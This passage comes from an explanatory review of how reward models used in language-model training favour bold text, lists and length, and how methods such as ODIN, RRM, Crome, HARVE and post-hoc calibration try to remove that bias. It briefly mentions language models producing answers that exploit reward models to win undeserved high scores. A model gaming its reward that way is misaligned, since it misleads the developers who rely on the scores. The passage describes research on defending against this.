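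The other 99% of the data had no formatted answers that lost, which probably made the reward model unusually easy to bias. But the original pairs also produced strong preferences when the researchers left the formatted answers in and added nothing. The win rates were 89% for bold text and 92.5% for lists.

The bias carried over to the language model's answers. In an earlier version of the study, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B write many answers to each prompt and kept the one that scored highest under a reward model biased towards bold text and lists. As the number of candidates increased, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Training the language model on the scores also made both formats more common. The increase was greater when the model wrote new answers for scoring throughout training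 than when it learned from one fixed batch.

### Expert, crowd and AI raters

Some sets of votes depend on style much more than others. Wang and colleagues tested their forum-trained reward models on votes from three kinds of rater, with and without style control. They predicted each vote from

*a* × (difference in reward scores) + *b*₁*z*₁ + *b*₂*z*₂ + *b*₃*z*₃ + *b*₄*z*₄

where each *z* is the difference in one of LMSYS's four style features. They fitted *a* and the *b*s to each set of votes, then measured how far the style terms reduced the loss.

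The style terms made little difference on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which trained annotators followed detailed guidelines and several people judged each answer, but they made a substantial difference on Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's judgements. This suggests that careful annotators respond less to style than casual visitors do, though expertise may not be the reason, because HelpSteer2 also differs in its guidelines, prompts and answers.

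The instructions given to raters may matter as much as their expertise. In the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately. Zhang and colleagues found bold text in 3.2% of the dataset's winning answers and 2.6% of its losing ones, a much smaller gap than in AlpacaEval. This fits Wu and Aji's finding that AI judges did better when they gave separate scores.

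The comparison between raters can miss style preferences that the raters share with the reward model, because style terms reduce the loss only if they improve on the reward score's predictions of votes. If HelpSteer2's annotators liked long answers exactly as much as the reward model did, adding a length term would not reduce the loss, and the annotators would seem indifferent to length.

Style can also hide improvement in a reward model. Larger reward models trained on more data relied less on style, which put them at a disadvantage in predicting votes when voters favored it. On Arena's votes, the 72-billion-parameter model clearly outperformed the 7-billion-parameter one only after style control.

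### A separate score for style

*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, a quality score *r*_Q and a length score *r*_L. Their sum has to predict people's choices, while a second loss separates them:

length loss = |correlation of *r*_Q with length| − correlation of *r*_L with length

Reducing this loss pushes the first correlation towards zero and the second towards one. A third loss keeps the weights behind the two outputs at right angles, so the outputs draw on different information. After training, the developer discards *r*_L and uses only *r*_Q to train the language model.

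The researchers tested this on votes from OpenAssistant, a volunteer-made dataset where people preferred the longer answer in 66% of test pairs. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

| Pairs in which people preferred | Plain reward model's accuracy | ODIN's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
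| The shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

These figures imply that the plain reward model chose the longer answer in about 78% of all pairs and ODIN in about 73%, still more often than people did. One likely reason is that ODIN measures correlation across answers to different prompts. That correlation can be near zero even if the reward model usually favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

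Eight college students then compared answers from language models trained with ODIN against answers from models trained with a plain reward model and a length penalty. They preferred the ODIN models' answers in all three comparisons. The researchers had matched the models for average answer length, so the result doesn't depend on a preference for short or long answers, but each comparison used only 60 prompts.

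ODIN assumes that quality has no correlation with length. If the longer answers in the data are better because they cover more, the length score will capture some of that advantage, and the developer will discard it along with the score.

Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to bold text and lists. Many batches of training data contain no bold text, which makes its correlation with the score unstable, so they grouped the pairs that contained it. The win rates fell to 50.5% for bold text and 53% for lists. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.7% in reasoning and hardly changed in the other categories. Deleting every pair with formatted answers instead removed 57% of the data and lowered accuracy in all four categories. However, the researchers had removed from RewardBench the pairs in which only one answer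 used the format, so the test could not detect a loss of accuracy on requests where a list makes the answer better.

### Training pairs that balance style

Another approach changes the data so that style no longer predicts the winner. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, did this by reusing answers to other prompts. For a question about tax, for example, they add pairs that follow two rules:

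- An answer about tax beats an answer about cooking.
- An answer about cooking ties with an answer about football.

If most winning answers in the original data use bold text, many of those answers now appear as off-topic answers that lose or tie, so bold text becomes a poor predictor of the winner. The researchers added only the new pairs that the original reward model misjudged by at least 0.2 in probability, which increased the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

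On RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on hard chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), by a separate team, also found the approach effective.

RRM assumes that a feature is irrelevant if its appeal doesn't depend on the prompt. This is less restrictive than ODIN's assumption, because a reward model can still learn that numbered steps suit a recipe. But bias can remain, because a reward model could follow both rules perfectly by checking whether each answer is on topic and then choosing the longer of two on-topic answers.

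Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, present a method called Crome, which adds pairs that differ in quality. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the attributes that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model has to score the better version higher. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to unrelated questions and treats them as ties, with a loss of

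tie loss = −½ [log σ(*d*) + log σ(−*d*)]

where *d* is the difference in scores and σ(*d*) is the Bradley–Terry win rate for that difference. This loss is smallest when the scores are equal.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| RRM | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
| Crome | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% |

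RRM gained 1.3 points on average here, compared with 3.5 in its own paper, which used different training data. Crome's largest gains were in safety and reasoning, so much of its advantage may come from better examples of accuracy rather than ignoring style. When a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the rewrites, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. In a second version of the test, which scored each answer separately, Crome led on average but was 3.3 points behind RRM on hard chat.

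Crome assumes that quality depends only on attributes that the rewriting model can identify, and that length and format are not among them. If clear layout matters to readers but is missing from Gemini's list, no rewritten pair will train the reward model to score it higher. The method also leaves some sensitivity to wording. When other researchers changed the text without changing its meaning, Crome's accuracy fell by about 20%, compared with 22% for RRM.

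*RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies features that seem to bias a particular reward model's scores, adds them to the losing answers, leaves the winning answers unchanged, and retrains the model on the new pairs. This trains the model to prefer the better answer even when the worse one has the more attractive style. Because the features are added only to losing answers, too much of this training could teach the model to penalise those features even where they help.

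### Correcting scores after training

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and correct its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, use

corrected score = score − average score of answers of similar length

The method estimates the average with a smooth curve that gives more weight to answers closest in length. Correcting 300,000 answers takes 30 seconds on one processor. Combined with a simple length penalty, the method raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 3.1 points across 33 reward models, but lowered it in four of them. Correcting for lists instead of length gained 1.9 points.

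This method assumes that longer answers are no better than shorter ones on average. Suppose 600-word answers score 1.0 higher than 200-word answers, and 0.4 of that reflects more complete coverage. The correction removes the full 1.0, so it underrates the longer answers by 0.4.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that both the length penalty and Huang and colleagues' method often made reward models less accurate when the better answer was longer, even as they improved accuracy when it was shorter. The paper's method, which intervenes inside the reward model as it scores, improved accuracy on pairs where judging by length would favor the worse answer, without lowering accuracy overall.

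Other recent methods also work inside a finished reward model. *SteerRM* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into separate features, to reduce the influence of style. *HARVE* (2026) edits the final layer, which turns the internal representation of an answer, *h*, into a score by multiplying it by a set of weights, *w*. The researchers compare good answers with versions designed to win undeserved high scores, and find the directions in *h* that distinguish them. They then calculate

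new *w* = *w* − (part of *w* that lies along those directions)

HARVE edits a reward model using only a small set of example pairs and no retraining. Across eight reward models, it made the scores harder to exploit than retraining did and preserved general accuracy. It assumes that the directions it removes carry little information about quality. If a direction represents both padding and thorough coverage, the edit will remove credit for both.

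### Tests that share the assumption

Many of the reported gains depend on how the test treats answer length. Liu and colleagues trained the same language model with three reward models and had an AI judge compare its answers with GPT-4's.

| Reward model used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
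| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

With length control, RRM and ODIN both look far better than the plain reward model. Without it, RRM is about two points better and ODIN is four points worse. The length-controlled test can't show whether the missing text was useful, because the test and ODIN are both based on the assumption that length should not count.

Tests of reward models also contain style cues. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the RewardBench 2 test for surface features that predict the right choice. In one of the test's six parts, length and formatting were the main signs of a losing answer. A reward model could do well on that part by penalising long, heavily formatted answers, even if it was no better at judging their content.

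### AI judges in place of people

Replacing human raters with AI judges changes the style preferences in the data but doesn't remove them. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared six AI judges with human voters on about 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, modelling each judge's score as the human preference plus a gap that depends on features of the answers. All six judges gave more credit than people did for bold text and less for length and creativity. For GPT-4.1, the gap rose by 0.25 logits for each standard deviation of bold text and fell by 0.54 logits for each standard deviation of length. The gaps were not statistically significant on technical questions, where the sample was smaller. The length result conflicts with evidence from Dubois and colleagues that an AI judge overvalued length more than people do, perhaps because that study compared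 rankings of whole models and this one compared individual answers. If AI judges do give less credit for length than people do, a developer who penalises long answers in the judges' scores will move the reward model further from human preferences, whether or not the penalty makes it a better measure of quality.
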